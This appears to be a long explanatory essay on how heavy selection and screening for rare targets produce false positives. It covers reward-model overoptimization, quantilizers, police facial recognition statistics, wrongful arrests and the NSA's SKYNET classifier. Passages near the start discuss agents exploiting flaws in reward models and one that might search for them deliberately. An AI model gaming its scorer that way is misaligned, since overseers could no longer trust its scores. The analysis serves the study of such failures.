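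Iyengar replicated a related finding that stronger models' wrong answers are more likely to pass a check. Stronger models' passing answers can still be more reliable. Suppose a weak model gets 20 of 100 answers right and 10% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model gets 90 right and 30% of its wrong answers pass. If all correct answers pass, 8 of the weak model's 28 passing answers are wrong, compared with 3 of the strong model's 93.

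Iyengar reports that as a small Llama model made more attempts at MATH problems, the share with at least one correct answer rose to as much as 98%, but the most common answer was correct only about 43% of the time. Attempts at the same problem also tend to fail together. If all problems were equally hard, the model's average success rate of 27% would give it a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

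Adding checkers can even reduce precision. Suppose a language model acting as a judge accepts any correct answer 90% of the time. Suppose also that 40% of wrong answers are plausible enough for 60% of judges to accept them, and that no judge accepts the rest. A single judge then accepts 24% of wrong answers. A very large panel deciding by majority vote accepts all the correct answers, but also all the plausible wrong ones, so it accepts 40% of wrong answers. If half of the answers are correct, precision falls from 79% to 71%. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for such a fall on one set of math problems but not on a set of science questions. On the math problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

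If the system picks the highest-scoring answer instead of any answer that passes, its success depends on the PPV at the very top of the scores. Iyengar's formula for this case contains the same comparison of densities that determines when artifacts displace targets.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit this danger in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by score, then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, weighting each action by its probability in the trusted distribution.

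With *q* = 1%, the actions in the top 1% become 100 times as likely as before and all the others become impossible. Since no action becomes more than 1 ÷ *q* times as likely, the expected harm is at most 1 ÷ *q* times what it is under the trusted distribution. If a person would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% would cause one at most once in 10,000 decisions. The bound holds even if every disastrous action is in the top 1%, and nobody has to know in advance which actions are disastrous.

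Best-of-100 has the same bound, because it also makes any action at most 100 times as likely. But the quantilizer's choice averages the 99.5th percentile of scores, while the winner of best-of-100 averages only the 99th.

When good actions are rare, a quantilizer with a strong guarantee seldom picks one. In the earlier invented search of ten million candidates, picking at random from the top 100 found a target about two-thirds of the time. That is a *q* of one in 100,000, so it could multiply the expected harm by 100,000. With *q* = 1%, the quantilizer would pick from the top 100,000, of whom only about 100 are targets, so it would succeed about once in 1,000 tries.

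The bound also depends on how often the trusted distribution produces harmful actions. If people cause a given harm in 2% of their decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% has no useful guarantee, because every action in the top 1% could be harmful. A model trained to imitate people may also take harmful actions that no person would, and the quantilizer can make those up to 100 times as likely.

Repeated decisions weaken the protection further. If harm depends on a whole sequence of actions, a quantilizer that chooses each step separately can make each action in a harmful sequence up to 1/*q* times as likely, and these factors multiply. With *q* = 10%, a harmful sequence of three steps can become 1,000 times as likely. Applying the quantilizer once to complete plans avoids this, but it requires a trusted distribution of plans. Even then, a trusted person might occasionally propose building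 an unrestricted optimizer, and that plan could rank near the top.

### How much worse do stronger optimizers make it?

The experiments give good evidence that heavy selection by a weak reward model can be worse than moderate selection, but less evidence about disasters. In the worst GSM8K result, best-of-8,192 was 5.6% less accurate than taking an ordinary answer, and a wrong answer to a school math problem does no further harm. A strong optimizer would be dangerous only if the flaws in its score also favored very harmful actions. Theory shows that this is possible, but a math test can't measure how often it happens.

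A more capable agent doesn't necessarily exploit a reward model more or faster. When Gao and colleagues replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked after almost the same amount of selection, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The larger model gained less from selection because its answers were already better without it. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

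When Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-*n* at equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score, even though it can make artifacts common and moved much further from the model's ordinary answers.

The fitted curves suggest that better reward models can keep selection useful for much longer. Selection also keeps helping if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, but Gao and colleagues measured declines, so their proxies did not meet these conditions. As with a pilot search, seeing no decline at *n* = 1,000 doesn't rule one out at a million.

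Checking is the stronger defense where it is accurate and takes little effort. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs accepts no false ones, so false positives no longer limit the results and more attempts can only help. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* presents a model with a similar result, in which errors in the proxy no longer affect decisions when reviewers can verify every claim. When reviewers can verify only some claims, authors gain more from improving how the work looks. Training an agent on partly checked answers may create the same incentive.

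Few tasks have perfect checkers, and putting more effort into an imperfect one brings limited gains. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that looks for possible errors in mathematical solutions and then votes on whether each one is real. As the system divided solutions into finer parts, it rejected a larger share of the wrong solutions, but the improvement leveled off. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) reports that Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined several weak checkers to narrow the gap between generating a correct answer and recognizing one.

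Developers can also collect new human labels for the agent's latest answers during training and use them to retrain the reward model. People then check the answers that the agent has learned to favor. Gao and colleagues calculate that repeated retraining would raise the final gold score, but their calculation relies on simplifying assumptions that they did not test.

All these experiments use agents that find flaws in the score by sampling or trial and error. An agent that understood how its scorer worked could look for flaws deliberately and find them without drawing millions of candidates. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

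## Screening in use: how precision follows the base rate

Officers check most live facial recognition alerts within minutes, so police records give an estimate of the PPV in a real search for rare targets. Two London forces have used the same brand of software at the same threshold, with similar rates of false alerts per face scanned. Nearly all of one force's alerts were correct, but the other force's only alert was false.

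The first force, the Metropolitan Police, scanned 3,147,436 faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and received 2,077 alerts, ten of them false. Deployments led to 962 arrests, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). In the force's table of deployments, the 295 entries from January 6 to October 16, 2026, add up to about 4.65 million faces and 2,878 alerts, 17 of them false.

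The second force, British Transport Police, covers the railways and began a trial at London stations in February 2026. By June it had scanned over 330,000 faces with one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports over 500,000 faces scanned in 18 deployments up to July, still with only one alert, at a cost of £320,000.

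British Transport Police told Jaffer (*'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, 2026) that no alert in its live facial recognition trial had led to a confirmed match by August. The force has extended the trial to November and added Underground stations (British Transport Police, *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*, 2026).

A third force, Western Australia Police, ran a trial in 2026. Eurasia Review's opinion article *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports the force's figures.

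| Police force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | 3.15 million | 2,077 | 10 | 3.2 | 99.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 3.7 | 99.4% |
| British Transport Police, to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0% |
| Western Australia Police, 2026 | over 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 8.8 | 96% |

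In June, the railway trial's rate was about three false alerts per million faces, almost the same as the Metropolitan Police's. But a rate based on one false alert is very uncertain. One false alert among 500,000 faces is compatible with a long-run rate from 0.05 to 11 per million. The 17 false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's 2026 record narrow the force's rate to between two and six per million.

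A PPV based on one alert is just as uncertain. If nine in ten railway alerts were correct in the long run, the first would still have a one in ten chance of being false. At Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales, cameras scanned 450 faces in 11 minutes one evening and produced one alert, which was correct (*Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)*, 2026). That session's PPV of 100% is no better a guide to the next alert than the railway's 0%.

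The lack of correct alerts on the railway is much stronger evidence. In 2026, the Metropolitan Police received about 616 alerts per million faces, not counting those it recorded as false. At that rate, 500,000 faces would have produced about 300 correct alerts. The railway had none, which implies with 95% confidence that its long-run rate was below six per million, or about a hundredth of the Metropolitan Police's.

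### The same threshold with different watchlists

British Transport Police told Jaffer that they had set a "deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people. But their FAQ gives the threshold as 0.64, the same as the Metropolitan Police's, and both forces use NEC's NeoFace software. The threshold therefore does not explain why their results differ.

The Metropolitan Police's watchlists in 2026 had between about 14,900 and 18,800 entries, much larger than British Transport Police's, which typically have several hundred to a few thousand (*Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy*, 2026). During the trial, British Transport Police's list includes only people of interest to that force, and only photographs it took in custody.

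A shorter list means fewer chances of a false match. If the railway list had 2,000 entries, scanning 500,000 faces took about a billion comparisons. The Metropolitan Police made over 80 billion comparisons in 2026 and had roughly one false alert per five billion. At the same false match rate, the expected number of false alerts in the railway trial would be 0.2, with about a 19% chance of at least one. The trial's result is therefore consistent with the growth formula, but the similarity between the two forces' rates per face is probably partly luck.

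The shorter list does not explain the lack of correct alerts. If people on a 2,000-entry railway list had been as likely to pass a camera and trigger an alert as those on the Metropolitan Police's list, the trial would have produced about 35 correct alerts. Even a list of 500 would have produced about nine. Either the people on the railway list rarely passed the cameras, or the software missed them when they did.

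Wanted people do pass through these areas. The railway trial has used King's Cross, according to Transport for London, and London Bridge, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*. The Metropolitan Police ran its own deployments at King's Cross on April 15 and near London Bridge station on July 1. The two deployments together scanned 54,300 faces and produced 14 alerts confirmed as correct, one unconfirmed and one false.

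British Transport Police also told Jaffer that officers at the railway deployments had arrested four people wanted by other forces, without using the software. The trial's rules kept such people off the watchlist, so the choice of whom to list probably explains much of the difference. Faces may also have been harder to match in the stations. According to the force's policy, crowding can increase both missed matches and false alerts.

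Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) allows a rough comparison of watchlist sizes at one location. In two city-center deployments in late 2025, with watchlists of under 3,000, the force scanned about 33,000 faces and received seven alerts, four of which led to arrests. In three more deployments there that December, with watchlists of around 9,000, it scanned about 97,000 faces and received 40 alerts, ten of which led to arrests. The force recorded none of the alerts as false.

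Tripling the list roughly doubled alerts per face, and a smaller share of those alerts led to arrests. This would be expected if the force had added people who were less likely to pass by or less urgently wanted, but the counts are too small to rule out chance.

### How rare is too rare

The Metropolitan Police's barrister told the High Court that finding wanted people in London was like looking for "stray needles" in a haystack, City AM reports. In the 2026 record, about one face in 1,600 triggered an alert that the force did not classify as false, while about one in 273,000 triggered a false alert. Although targets were rare, false alerts were nearly 170 times rarer than the other alerts.

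The London figures therefore show that a search for rare targets can produce more correct alerts than false ones. The next table holds false alerts at the Metropolitan Police's rate of 3.7 per million faces and varies the number of correct alerts.

| Correct alerts per million faces | PPV |
|---|---|
| 616 (Metropolitan Police, 2026) | 99.4% |
| 37 | 91% |
| 3.7 | 50% |
| 0.37 | 9% |

The PPV would still exceed 90% if correct alerts became 16 times rarer. If they became 1,600 times rarer, most alerts would be false, even if the software made no more mistakes than before.

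The base rate also varies within London. The Metropolitan Police scanned about 109,000 faces in three deployments in Brixton in 2026 and received 75 alerts. Four deployments in Leicester Square scanned about 111,000 faces and produced 18 alerts. None of the alerts at either site was recorded as false. At 3.7 false alerts per million faces, the expected PPV would be about 99.5% in Brixton and 98% in Leicester Square.

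A lower base rate and a higher false alert rate both contributed to Western Australia's lower PPV. Correct alerts there were about 2.8 times rarer per face than in London in 2026, and false alerts were 2.4 times more common. With only eight false alerts, part of the difference in false alert rates may be chance.

The Metropolitan Police also tested cameras fixed to lampposts and buildings in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. In 24 operations, the force scanned 470,000 faces, made 173 arrests and recorded one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (2026). If each arrest followed a correct alert, the PPV was at least 99.4%. Statewatch's *Police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) notes that the force had not released its full evaluation but planned to include the details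 in an annual report due around October 2026.

South West Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The odds that an alert was correct therefore rose more than a thousandfold, from 1:7 to about 178:1. The share of wanted people in the crowds is unlikely to have grown that much, so most of the improvement must have come from a lower false alert rate per face.

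### One blood test for several conditions

The precision of prenatal blood screening also depends on the base rate. Laboratories examine DNA in a pregnant woman's blood for signs of several chromosomal conditions in the fetus, some much rarer than others. The figures below are invented and assume that, for each condition, the test detects 99% of affected pregnancies and wrongly flags one in 2,000 unaffected ones.

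| Share of pregnancies affected | Correct results per million pregnancies | False positives per million | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 3,300 | 498 | 87% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 495 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 500 | 17% |

A positive result is probably right for the most common condition and probably wrong for the rarest, so a doctor who quoted a single PPV for the whole test would mislead many patients. In practice, the test may also be more accurate for some conditions than for others.

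Doctors can check a positive result with a diagnostic test on cells from the pregnancy. They can also discover many missed cases after birth, which lets researchers estimate the miss rate. Police have no comparable way to learn that a wanted person walked past their cameras unnoticed.

### Rate per face and rate per alert

A passer-by needs to know how often a scanned face triggers a false alert, while a police officer needs to know how often an alert is wrong. At the Metropolitan Police's 2026 rate of 3.7 false alerts per million faces, someone who isn't on the watchlist and walks past the cameras 500 times has about a one in 550 chance of triggering a false alert. One alert in 169 was wrong.

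British Transport Police confuse the two rates in their answers to common questions. They write that, in the Metropolitan Police's experience, about "1 in 230,000 recognitions" is incorrect. That is close to the rate per face, but a reader could easily take "recognition" to mean an alert and so underestimate the share of alerts that are false by a factor of more than a thousand.

The total number of people wrongly flagged grows with the number of faces scanned, so neither rate gives it alone. Statewatch reports that the British government is paying for 40 more camera vans, for a total of 50. If police forces scan ten times as many faces in similar places and both rates stay the same, they should expect ten times as many false alerts.

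In public, police mostly quote the rate per face, such as the Metropolitan Police's 0.0003%. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts for "last year", also among more than three million faces. For the railway trial, Big Brother Watch instead emphasized that the only alert was wrong.

Well under 1% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were false, so the false-alert rate does not support Big Brother Watch's case against the force. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch instead told the BBC that most people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The 962 arrests are consistent with her claim, since they equal 46% of the 2,077 alerts.

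Her figure and the force's can both be right because they are based on different definitions of a target. The watchlist also includes people under court-imposed conditions, whom officers may only want to check. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a deployment in which officers briefly questioned a man after an alert and let him go. Police later said the alert concerned court restrictions. The alert was correct if a target is anyone on the watchlist, but false if a target is someone police should arrest. In 2026, about 52% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts led to arrests.

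Some published figures are wrong. Statewatch writes that scanning in London led to 44 arrests in the first four months of 2026, but the Metropolitan Police's table lists about 500.

Chaggar also objected that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what proportion of the people scanned were black. If half were black and everyone had the same risk of being falsely flagged, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve black people about one time in 18. If a fifth were black, this would happen about one time in 13,000.

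Even a significant difference would not by itself show that the software is less accurate for black people. A person's risk of a false match also depends on how many similar people are on the watchlist, as in NIST's formula for mixed galleries.

Reuters reports that civil liberties campaigners object to police checking everyone who walks past without any reason to suspect them. That objection would remain even if the PPV were higher. Statewatch, which wants police to stop most uses of facial recognition, expects arguments based on inaccuracy to become less convincing as the software improves.

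### Missed targets and undiscovered false alerts

Police records leave out misses, so the Metropolitan Police's recorded PPV would still be 99.4% if their cameras missed half the watchlisted people who walked past. A force could estimate the miss rate by adding volunteers to a test list and having them walk past the cameras during a normal deployment. Without such a test, an operator could raise the threshold and report a better PPV while missing more wanted people.

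The reported number of false alerts may also be too low. The Metropolitan Police's 2026 table lists 49 unconfirmed alerts as true and none as false, and another 13 have no classification. If all 62 were false, the number of false alerts would rise from 17 to 79, and the PPV would fall from 99.4% to about 97%, which is still high.

The table also contains clerical errors. For a deployment in Uxbridge on October 1, it gives a false alert rate of 0.00008%, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%, a hundred times higher. For Catford on September 10, it lists 13 alerts in total but 13 true alerts and one false alert. These errors barely affect the totals, but they matter to anyone using the figures for a single deployment.

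Police forces also choose where and when to scan. The Metropolitan Police mostly send cameras to places they classify as crime hotspots, where they expect to find people on the watchlist. More than 60% of the people arrested in the Croydon pilot had committed their offenses in Croydon, according to Biometric Update. A PPV measured in a hotspot may overstate the PPV at a railway station or in a quiet suburb.

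Where police use facial recognition cameras also affects who is at risk of a false alert. Biometric Update's *UK police begins live facial recognition trials at railway stations* describes a report by Garbett, a Green Party politician in London. She argues that police use the cameras disproportionately in areas with more black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity residents than the London average. If she is right, people in those areas would face more false alerts even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

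Arrest and crime figures cannot fill these gaps. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. British Transport Police also reported less crime during their deployments, but the software identified no wanted people, and they attributed the fall to the wider police operation and the extra officers at the stations.

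## Cases in which a search pointed to the wrong person

Individual cases show how a false match leads to an arrest, while police statistics record only that an alert was false. One of the best documented cases began with a fingerprint.

### A fingerprint from Madrid

On March 11, 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a stolen van and, through INTERPOL, sent the FBI images of fingerprints from the bag. On May 6, the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because its laboratory had concluded that one of the prints was his. On May 19, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, and a court released Mayfield the next day.

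The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reconstructs the error. An FBI examiner marked seven points on the print where a ridge ends or splits in two. A computer then searched FBI databases, which held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people, and listed up to 20 high-scoring candidates from each. Daoud's fingerprints were not in any of the databases. Mayfield's were in the criminal database because he had been arrested as a teenager in 1985, though the case was dismissed.

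Mayfield's print had the fourth-highest score among the 20 candidates, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The candidate list showed no names. Once the examiner decided that Mayfield's print matched, he stopped comparing the others, as was usual in the laboratory.

Ten of the features that the FBI used to identify Mayfield later helped other FBI examiners identify Daoud. In both men's prints, these features had similar positions and directions, with the same number of ridges between them. The Office of the Inspector General found no systematic study of how rare this is, but in published examples of similar prints from different people, the prints shared at most eight or nine features. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert who also attributed the print to Mayfield, had never seen two people's prints share eight. He added that many American laboratories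 were comfortable making an identification from eight.

One search of a large database can turn up a closer resemblance between two people's fingerprints than an examiner who checks ordinary suspects may ever see. Suppose one person in 50 million has a finger similar enough to a given print to mislead an examiner. If police check one innocent suspect, the chance that the suspect has such a finger is one in 50 million. If they search 47 million people, the chance that at least one of them does is about 61%. Agreement that is convincing for a single suspect may therefore be too weak for the best match among millions.

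Ken Smith, who served for 14 years on a board that investigated examiners' mistakes, told the Inspector General's staff that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications. All but one had started with a computer search. His tally leaves out correct identifications, so it doesn't give an error rate, but it fits the explanation that searches produce unusually confusing candidates.

### How examiners saw features that were not there

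The examiner eventually marked 15 points of agreement between the print and Mayfield's finger. Ten of them also appeared on Daoud's finger, but the other five did not. The print was blurred or ambiguous in those five places, and the Office of the Inspector General concluded that the examiner had read the features into it after seeing them in Mayfield's print.

The examiner had marked seven features for the computer before he knew of Mayfield's print. Afterwards he changed the type or position of five of them, each time to fit Mayfield's print better. Daoud's print later confirmed his original reading of four of the five.

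The examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges, none of which matched Daoud's finger. One examiner found a pair of dots "very persuasive", although they appeared in only one of the FBI's several prints of Mayfield's finger. The upper left of the print from the bag did not match Mayfield at all, which the examiners explained by supposing that another finger had touched the bag there.

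The computer search had selected Mayfield because his fingerprint resembled the seven marked features, so agreement on those features added little new evidence. Comparing features the search had not used would have been a better test, but the five nonexistent points were all among those unused features.

Three more people checked the match and made the same mistake. A second FBI examiner, who knew the first examiner's conclusion, confirmed the match, and their unit chief agreed. Moses, who was from outside the FBI, reached the same conclusion on the day that Spanish police named Daoud. All four men compared the same two unusually similar prints, so their errors were not independent. Some countries require 12 points of agreement, but that rule would not have prevented the error, because the examiners believed they had 15.

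The search explains only part of the error. Spanish police compared the print with Mayfield's and told the FBI on April 13 that the result was negative. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". The Inspector General concluded that the examiners could have avoided the mistake by applying their own rules more strictly, especially the rule that one unexplained difference excludes a match.

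By then, the FBI had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The examiners hadn't known this when they made the identification, but one admitted that they might have reconsidered it more skeptically if the suspect hadn't had this background. The investigation found nothing that specifically linked Mayfield to the bombings.

The Inspector General recommended that examiners record the features of a crime scene print before they see any candidate. This would at least show which features they noticed only later.

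### Three arrests after face searches

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake IDs to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. West Fargo police ran the photograph from one of the IDs through software from Clearview AI, whose gallery contains more than 60 billion images from websites and social media, according to PPC Land. The search returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee.

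A Fargo detective obtained a warrant, and US marshals arrested Lipps that July. Prosecutors dropped the charges on December 24, after her bank records indicated that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. She had spent nearly six months in custody, although part of her detention in Tennessee was also for unrelated probation violations, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

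According to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, Fargo's police chief at the time acknowledged that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with the banks' surveillance images. West Fargo had used only the photograph on the fake ID. The person who carries a fake ID may not be the person pictured on it, so even a correct match might not have identified the thief.

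Lipps's lawsuit alleges that an investigator in West Fargo considered the same lead and declined to seek a warrant. A police captain there called facial recognition "close to a last-ditch effort", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. If the allegation is true, two departments had the same false match and only Fargo's acted on it, so the Fargo investigation explains her arrest at least as much as the search does.

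The complaint also alleges that Fargo police had no corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*). The city and the detective deny this, and maintain in their answer to the lawsuit that investigators also used other methods and broke no law (Biometric Update, *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*). They acknowledge that the department had no written policy on facial recognition and gave its officers no in-house training in it.

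The other two arrests followed searches in Jacksonville, Florida. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that investigators searched with surveillance footage of a man who had sold a stolen car, and the software returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in jail and told a local television station he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

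An "85 percent match" is a similarity score, not the probability that the software found the right man. Florida's shared system has about 15 million mugshots and 25 million license photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. If one stranger's photograph in a million scored 85 or higher against a probe image, a search of all 40 million would find about 40 photographs of strangers with scores that high.

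An investigator at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance images through facial recognition software to identify a man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The software returned Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, as a match. Dillon told police he had been far away at the time, but they used the face match to dispute his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. He was later cleared, and the ACLU sued on his behalf in June 2026.

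The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denied that facial recognition was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. Sheriff T.K. Waters said of Dillon's case that he would "probably kick you out of my office" if a face match were the only grounds offered for an arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the shared system, said that results are never "matches" and that police must investigate independently. Both offices agree with the critics that police should not rely on a face match alone, but disagree with them about whether police did.

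In another Jacksonville case, the software correctly identified the man in two photographs, but police arrested him although he was innocent. A sex offender had taken the photographs from the man's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer, Biometric Update reports. Because the match was correct, the search would count as a success in statistics on false matches, and no improvement in face recognition could have prevented the error.

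Lipps, Richardson and Dillon all lived far from the crimes, as one would expect of false matches from a large gallery, because most people in it live far from any particular crime. Suppose half of culprits live nearby but only 1% of the gallery does. A local address then multiplies the odds that a candidate is the culprit by 50, while a distant address roughly halves them. Distance alone is therefore weak evidence of innocence, but police with a distant candidate lack the strong evidence of guilt that a local address would give. Distant suspects may also be overrepresented among known mistakes, because they can more easily prove they were elsewhere.

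### Why a lineup repeats the search's mistake

The only other investigative step that Reason identified in Richardson's case was a photo lineup, which investigators showed to a witness and his brother. The ACLU explained in its complaint in the Dillon case why this is a poor check. If the culprit is missing from the gallery, the software still returns the people in it who look most like his picture. Police then place a photograph of one of these candidates among photographs of fillers, other innocent people chosen because they resemble the candidate. The fillers resemble the culprit only through their resemblance to the candidate, so the candidate is likely to look most like the person the witness remembers.

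The witness and the software both rely on resemblance, so they can make the same mistake, as the students did in the lineup experiment. The same resemblance may also mislead a second witness who saw the culprit.

Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams requires police to have evidence independent of the face search before they seek a warrant. An opinion article in Eurasia Review proposes that police elsewhere apply a similar test by setting aside the software's suggestion and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime.

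The lineup in Richardson's case would fail this test because police would not have put him in it without the search. In Mayfield's case, only facts about his religion, clients and contacts would remain.

Under the rule, a false match alone can no longer put someone in jail, though police may still misread the other evidence and arrest the wrong person.

### How many wrongful arrests there have been

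By June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police had arrested since 2019 because of false face matches. That September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

These counts include only known cases, and some cases take years to become public. In April 2026, the ACLU named Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth known case, though she was arrested in 2021. According to her lawyers, she spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited.

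These cases show that a false match can lead to months in jail, and which checks failed. Nobody can calculate from them how often this happens, because the number of searches American police have run and the number of unnoticed mistakes are unknown. A person with no time cards or bank records may be unable to prove a mistake. An ACLU lawyer said that police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of AI.

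British police run more than 25,000 searches a month on their national database, Eurasia Review reports. If American police had searched at that rate for seven years, the 16 known wrongful arrests would be about one in 130,000 searches. If only one wrongful arrest in 100 had become public, the rate would be one in 1,300. Both assumptions are guesses, and the known cases don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

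Better records would narrow the range, but Britain lacks them too. According to Big Brother Watch, the police inspectorate found that forces were not recording how they used face searches of stored images, and that some officers treated the scores as entirely accurate and made no further inquiries.

### Phones that behave like a courier's

In 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) searched for al-Qaeda couriers by behavior instead of appearance. Their slides, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe a program called SKYNET that searched about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. It used metadata, here records of where phones went and when they made or received calls.

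The analysts started with seven phones belonging to known couriers and compared about 80 features of phone use. Other slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* collection list behaviors the program searched for, such as repeatedly visiting certain places, receiving calls but never making them, swapping SIM cards and frequently switching the phone off.

To test the method, the analysts left out one courier at a time and trained a classifier to distinguish the remaining six couriers' phones from 100,000 randomly chosen phones. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to couriers. At a threshold that missed half of the known couriers, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. When the analysts added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", that rate fell to 0.008%.

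A rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones gives about 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008% gives 4,400. The number of couriers is unknown, so the table includes several possible values.

| Couriers among 55 million phones | Couriers flagged | PPV at a false alarm rate of 0.18% | PPV at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

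Unless Pakistan had many thousands of couriers, most of the phones above either threshold belonged to other people. The reported rates are also uncertain. The miss rate was measured on only seven couriers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. The false alarm rate of 0.008% corresponds to eight phones in 100,000, so there could be anywhere from 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms among 55 million phones. The slide that explains the test mentions leaving couriers out of the training data, but not random phones. If the analysts trained and tested the classifier on the same random phones, the true false alarm rate was probably higher.

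The analysts were encouraged to find that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were "tasked", meaning the NSA was already monitoring them. A random selection of 500 would have included 0.64 on average, so the ranking was about 33 times better than chance at finding monitored phones. But that average implies that the NSA was monitoring roughly 70,000 phones in this population, and most of their owners were presumably not couriers. The analysts may also have used some of the 21 as training examples. The result therefore shows that the score picked out phones of interest to the NSA, but not how many of them belonged to couriers.

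The 100,000 test phones are also too few to show much about the very top of the list. The top 500 of 55 million phones are one in every 110,000, so the test set would contain about one phone with such an extreme score.

### A journalist near the top

One slide identifies Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore. It labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and also says he works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. The Intercept (2015) found no evidence in the presentation to support the label. It quoted Peter Bergen, a journalist who interviewed Osama bin Laden, as saying that Zaidan had access to al-Qaeda that no Western reporter had.

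The analysts did not publish the features that gave Zaidan his score, but his work probably explains it. A reporter who travels to meet militants may visit the same places and contact some of the same people as their couriers do. The program may have measured his behavior correctly, just as face recognition correctly measures the likeness between twins. The mistake would then be treating courier-like behavior as proof that someone is a courier.

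Zaidan already had a number in a US government database of more than a million people with suspected connections to terrorism. If officials had listed him because of the same contacts, the list and the program shared a source of error, so their agreement was weak evidence that the program worked, though an analyst could easily have taken it as confirmation.

*The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), an Ars Technica article reposted by Gorilla Radio Blog, calls Zaidan the program's highest-rated target. But the slide ranks his phone first only among those that had traveled to the two cities, so its place in the full list is unknown.

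The claim about killings is also an inference. The courier slides describe their findings as preliminary and do not mention drone strikes, and the other presentation includes a step in which analysts sort the results. The arithmetic shows that killing people based on this score alone would have meant killing many who were not couriers, but it does not show that anyone did so.

The NSA did not tell SPYSCAPE whether it still used the program. A judge dismissed a lawsuit by Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American who alleged that the US had tried to kill him, after the government argued that the case would expose military secrets. The public therefore doesn't know what part, if any, SKYNET's scores played in choosing targets.
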